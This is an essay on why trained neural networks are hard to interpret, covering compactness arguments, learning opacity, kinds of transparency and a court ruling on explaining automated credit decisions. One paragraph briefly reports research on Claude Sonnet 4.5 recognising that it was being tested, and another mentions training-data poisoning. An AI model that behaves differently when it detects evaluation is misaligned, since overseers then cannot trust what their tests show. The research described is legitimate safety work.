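Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone will reverse engineer a large model. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that it may be impossible to compress a terabyte of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Lillicrap and Kording share this doubt. Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should start from patterns across the whole network.

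This argument depends on what the explanation has to include. If a model has memorised millions of facts, no short text can contain them all. But its method for looking up a fact could be much simpler than the facts, just as the click program's method is simpler than its table of counts. A few lines of trigonometry explain most of what the modular addition network does, even though it has over 200,000 weights. ARC's network has only 432 weights, but no one has found a short explanation of it, so a small state doesn't guarantee a simple procedure.

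Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, has also moved away from full reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend choosing a specific safety problem, trying the simplest method first and measuring whether it helps. One of their examples is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Without needing to know how the model produced its answers, researchers found internal activity associated with this recognition and suppressed it to see whether the model would behave worse. The search for features linked to emergent misalignment has a similarly limited aim.

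Nanda and his colleagues therefore agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott more than the titles suggest, since both groups have given up on fully explaining a large model as the immediate goal. ARC has kept that goal, and argues that researchers have spent too much time partly understanding huge models and too little fully understanding slightly complicated ones. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls the search for mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet".

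ARC's side gained some support in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a way to estimate a network's average output or loss by calculating how its weights transform the whole range of inputs. For wide networks with random weights, this was more efficient than running the network on random examples. But a random network hasn't learned anything, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on a trained one. The paper conjectures that some such method can always at least match sampling if it is also given the history of training or of how the weights were selected. If that information is necessary, someone who has every weight will still need to know something about how the network was trained to make the best use of them.

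Such a method might not give people any understanding. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability", because it wants an algorithm that can use a network's structure to estimate any quantity someone asks about. The algorithm could predict how often a model will fail even if nobody can say how the model works.

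## Does knowing the learning algorithm explain what the system does?

Lillicrap and Kording answer that it explains a neural network better than anything else we have at present. Their argument has four steps:

1. People can understand a system only if they have a description of it that is compact enough to grasp.
2. A network's architecture, objective and learning rule have such a description, because they fit into a few pages of code.
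3. A network that does well in a complicated world must store a great deal of particular knowledge about that world, and nobody knows how to compress this knowledge into a few pages.
4. For now, therefore, we understand a trained network best through the process that produced it.

They suspect that the same is true of the brain, which also stores what it learns as changes to a huge number of connections. Human DNA contains at most about 6 × 10^9 bits, far too few to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one. So they advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. For example, they would study the general wiring patterns that genes probably specify before mapping which cell connects to which.

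### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Lillicrap and Kording illustrate compactness with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, although people have long tried to put such rules into books. Assuming 800 moves with 100 reasonable options each, Go has about 10^1600 plausible games. If each new fact ruled out half of the remaining games, 18 facts would single out one game of tic-tac-toe, but Go would require more than 5,300. Lillicrap and Kording also think the rules of good Go play have a long tail, so a player who has learned any small number of them still has a lot to gain from the rest.

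The number of possible games is, on its own, weak evidence that Go has no simple rule for winning. In one version of Nim, two players start with two heaps of 3,000 stones and take turns removing any number of stones from one heap. Whoever takes the last stone wins. There are more than 10^1800 possible games, yet the second player can always win by taking the same number of stones from the other heap. The failure of all those Go books is better evidence that Go has no such rule.

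Go also raises a problem for the third step. By the description-length argument, the code and seed of a program that learns only from self-play can completely describe its learned state, but they don't help anyone understand its moves. So the argument has to be about descriptions that people can use, not just short ones.

The argument is more convincing for knowledge that comes from the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, and people recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects. Lillicrap and Kording also report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. People could not understand even these smaller networks in any meaningful sense.

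### Why a network is not like a gas

Many neuroscientists hope to explain how the brain performs complex tasks without listing every cell, much as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording think the analogy fails because the atoms in a gas are identical and their states depend only on recent events, whereas each brain cell may be unique and its state may depend on events as far back as the animal's birth.

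Two molecules of the same gas can swap places and speeds without changing its temperature or pressure. Queries in the click program are not interchangeable in this way, because swapping the counts of two queries may change both answers even though the average count stays the same. Someone who knows only the average cannot say which document ranks first for either query.

Lillicrap and Kording add that a compact model cannot carry out a task that depends on facts it leaves out. But they expect compact models to work where the relevant part of the world is simple. For example, scientists can accurately model the reflex that keeps the gaze steady by turning the eyes the opposite way when the head turns.

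Simon and colleagues hope for a physics of neural network training that would forecast aggregate quantities such as the loss. They avoid the mistake this argument warns against, because a few numbers may be enough for such forecasts. A description that could be used to recognise a balloon would have to contain much more.

### Explaining one answer at a time

Parts of a learned state can explain particular answers even if the whole state is impossible to summarise. Almost none of the click program's possible answer tables have a short description, but for any one query, two counts fully explain why B is on top. Such explanations are harder to find in a language model, but circuit tracing revealed part of one, in which Texas is a step between Dallas and Austin.

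Lillicrap and Kording can reply that the understanding they want is a description that would let programmers write a powerful image recogniser or Go program directly, without training it. Knowing about one step in one answer falls far short of that. They accept that a simplified model may be useful for a limited purpose, such as predicting eye movements. They could also point out that the click program's code shows which two counts to look up, but nobody knows in advance which parts of a network a new question will involve.

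This is a good reply to someone who claims to understand the whole network. But a person can explain a single answer without being able to build the system, just as a mechanic can explain why a car won't start without being able to design one.

The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay is more hopeful about describing the network as a whole. In *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), she agrees that labels such as "face detector" for single units are far from a full account of image networks, but thinks more compact descriptions may be possible. Some networks work just as well with only a fraction of their weights, and in one study researchers could predict as many as 95% of a model's weights from the other 5%. These results show that the weights are highly repetitive, but what remains may still be too much for a person to understand, since 5% of Chinchilla's weights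 would be 3.5 billion numbers.

Lindsay also points out that the training data are not compact. ImageNet contains over a million photographs, and she asks whether scientists must include all of them in a description of how vision works or could replace them with a set of statistics. Nobody has found such statistics. So the few pages of code in Lillicrap and Kording's second step explain how a network would learn from any data set, but they leave out most of what shaped a particular network.

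### Understanding the learning itself

Even someone who has both the code and the data may not understand how a system learns. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) distinguishes two problems. Prediction opacity means we don't know which patterns in the world a trained network relies on. Learning opacity means we don't understand how its weights change during training.

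Researchers already have a complete and exact description of the training process. According to Stein and Raidl, researchers still lack pragmatic understanding, which is the ability to predict the general character of the outcome without doing the full calculation, and to steer it. This exposes a gap in the four-step argument. Lillicrap and Kording claim that a compact description is necessary for understanding, but their conclusion also requires it to be more or less sufficient.

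Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties that neural networks share with complex systems in nature: sensitivity to starting conditions, feedback and sensitivity to context.

A simple model of an animal population shows what sensitivity to starting conditions means. If x is the population as a share of its maximum, the next generation is

x ← 4x(1 − x)

After ten generations, a population that started at 0.51 is at about 0.53, while one that started at 0.52 is at about 0.996. Stein and Raidl think a neural network's precise starting weights matter less than the probability distribution from which the software draws them. They cite an experiment by Kaiming He and colleagues in which a network learned with one distribution but not with another that differed in a single parameter. In another experiment, such a change altered the error rate on new examples by up to about 12 percentage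 points.

These cases are less mysterious than the population model because researchers can calculate some of the effects beforehand. Suppose the starting weights shrink every signal to 70% of its size at each layer. After 30 layers, about 1/44,000 of the signal is left, so the inputs hardly affect the output and the earliest weights hardly change during training. Kaiming He and colleagues used such a calculation to choose the starting distribution that worked. The calculation requires the architecture and the starting distribution, but no trained weights.

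Feedback is a problem because the change in each weight depends on the other weights, which are changing too. Take a network with two weights in a row, whose output for an input of 1 is w₁w₂ and should be 1. Gradient descent changes the first weight by

w₁ ← w₁ + η × (1 − w₁w₂) × w₂

and changes the second in the same way, with w₁ and w₂ swapped. If both weights are 0.1 and the step size η is 0.1, each grows by about 0.01. By the time both have reached 0.5, the error has fallen from 0.99 to 0.75, but the steps are almost four times as large because each weight amplifies the changes in the other. If both weights start at zero, neither ever moves.

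Researchers have no formula for the outcome in large networks, so they have to run the training and generalise from the results. Their conclusions are therefore only as reliable as their experiments. Stein and Raidl cite critics who say that machine learning experiments often favour the result their designers want, measure little besides performance, and rely on poorly defined concepts.

The result of training depends on the data. In a 2009 experiment, a network learned to distinguish rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Its accuracy on new shapes depended on whether it first trained on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and on when it switched to the harder shapes.

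Stein and Raidl also describe a 2017 experiment in which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang altered a single training image so slightly that people could not see the difference. After retraining, the classifier changed its predictions for 16 of 30 test images. Nobody could have foreseen this just by looking at the training images, but Koh and Liang could because they had used the trained weights and the data to calculate which change to the image would do the most damage to those 30 predictions.

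Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing these three properties would fundamentally change how networks learn. They suspect that reducing opacity may be "a pipe dream" unless systems are built to be interpretable from the start. This seems too pessimistic, because the work on sharpness has partly explained one regularity of training in networks that have all three properties. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that researchers may get further by describing training in less detail, and say that nobody has yet tested whether explanations of training hold across different data sets.

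### Which part of a trained network is opaque?

Creel divides transparency into three kinds. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a system runs. Structural transparency means understanding how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data involved.

A system can have any of these without the others. For example, cosmologists knew which model two of their standard programs were meant to calculate, but they found errors in the code only when they compared the results. Even correct code would not show that cosmic rays had flipped bits in a balloon-borne telescope's computer. Scientists need to know about the hardware and the data stored during that flight to find that out.

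| Kind of transparency | Training program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | High, because programmers know the learning rule | Low, because the learned procedure is mostly unknown |
| Structural | High, because they can read how the code applies the rule | Disputed |
| Run | Depends on records of the data, their order, the seed and the hardware | Depends on records of the input, the weights, the other requests in the batch and the hardware |

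Creel grants that, at least for smaller networks, someone with the weights and an input can trace every unit's response, and so in one sense knows how the code carries out the learned algorithm. She thinks functional transparency is still missing, because nobody can say why the network classified an image correctly or how much each unit contributed. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies her account and concludes that trained networks also lack structural transparency, because it isn't clear how the weights carry out whatever algorithm the network has learned.

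Duede's reading fits Creel's definition better. Creel requires people to understand how the code produces the result, and she argues that following one input through to its output is not enough. She also rejects the idea that computers are opaque because they are too fast to follow. A programmer can examine the record of a fast calculation afterwards, although this doesn't help if the record would take longer than a lifetime to read.

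In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traces this difficulty to the scale at which machine learning operates, and distinguishes it from opacity caused by secrecy or a lack of technical training. Scale here includes complexity as well as size. Programmers may write clear code and people may understand the data, but the interaction between the two becomes too complicated to follow. In a passage that Creel quotes, Burrell describes a mismatch between optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

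One of Burrell's examples is a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might look for a horizontal bar or a closed loop, but the network's inner units don't divide the task this way. Letting trained engineers inspect the network removes the opacity caused by secrecy and by lack of technical skill, but not the opacity caused by this mismatch.

The click program would not become opaque in this sense even with a billion counts, because each count has the same obvious meaning and affects the answer to only one query. In a neural network, one weight can affect the answers to many different inputs, and its effect depends on other weights. Google's engineers hand-craft most of their ranking signals partly to avoid this opacity.

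### A network that is always right

The contrast between how a network is trained and the network that results is especially clear in mathematics. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) say there is nothing mysterious about how people train a network, since students in a first course often write the code, but they regard the trained network as opaque.

They compare two ways of using a computer to support the four colour theorem, which says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a program that checked 1,834 cases and ran for over a month. Nobody could check every step by hand, but Appel and Haken knew exactly how the program examined each case, because it followed the method they would have used themselves.

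Duede and Davey then imagine a mathematician who trains a neural network to recognise which graphs (networks of points and lines) can be coloured with four colours. The network has made no mistakes in testing, and it takes about a minute to classify all the cases it is given as four-colourable. The mathematician knows precisely how the training worked and has good evidence that the network is reliable. But nobody knows what method the network used on these cases, so Duede and Davey don't count its output as a proof. They would accept the result if an opaque system wrote out a proof and a transparent program checked it.

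Scientists can sometimes use a network's predictions without knowing how it makes them. Duede describes how mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of a knot from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, which suggested that the property and the measurements were related. The mathematicians then calculated that the network's accuracy depended most on three of the measurements, and used those three to formulate a conjecture. Not knowing how the network works doesn't weaken this work, because a proof of the conjecture doesn't rely on the network being right.

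### Two kinds of why-question

The training recipe may explain why a whole group of systems acquires an ability. OpenAI's small code models, for example, learned to close quoted text with the matching mark because the wrong mark increases the loss and Python code is full of quoted text. This explanation uses the objective and a rough description of the data, so it applies to any network that learns the task in this way, whatever its random seed. For the same reason, it can't be used to identify which method a particular network uses. Networks that learned modular addition by gradient descent, for instance, ended up with at least two different methods.

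The question of why a system gave one output rather than another concerns that particular system and input. Suppose a code model closes a piece of text with a double quotation mark when it should have used a single one. The training objective can't explain the mistake, because it favoured the correct mark. A researcher who knows which connections copy the type of the opening mark could look for where they failed.

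The researcher could also change one thing in the input and run the model again. If the model gets the mark right when the quoted text is shorter but otherwise similar, the length probably contributed to the error. Running the model uses its learned state, but the researcher doesn't have to interpret the weights.

A comparison can also vary the training data, as MAGIC does when it estimates the effect of leaving out certain examples. In a few cases, such as the first result the click program shows, the code alone explains the answer and no comparison is needed.

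### A refused phone contract

In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what explanation a company owes someone affected by an automated decision. In case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month, relying on Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment of her creditworthiness. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in this position to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her enough. She asked another court to enforce that decision, and it referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

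The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough on its own, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The Court suggested that a company could instead tell people to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. If a company believes that the information includes trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

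An invented formula shows why the Court's suggestion is useful. Suppose a company calculates

score = 30 + 10 × (years at current address) − 20 × (missed payments)

and accepts anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant who has lived at the same address for one year and has missed no payments scores 40, so the company refuses. "We would have accepted you after one more year at your address" explains this refusal in a way that most people can understand. The applicant could work this out from the formula too, but probably not if it had hundreds of terms.

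The formula contains both the fixed program and the learned state, since the company got the numbers 10 and 20 from data about earlier customers. The learning algorithm is the statistical method that produced those numbers. Disclosing only that method would explain even less about the refusal, because the same method could have produced very different numbers from other data.

A comparison can be true but misleading. Another applicant, with one year at the address and one missed payment, scores 20. Without the missed payment the score would be 40, and the company would still refuse. If the company told the applicant only that it would have refused anyway, the missed payment would seem not to matter, although it lowered the score by 20 points.

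The comparison also doesn't explain why the company's formula rewards people for staying at one address. To explain that, the company would have to describe how it trained the formula, including which earlier customers' data it used and what it trained the formula to predict about them.
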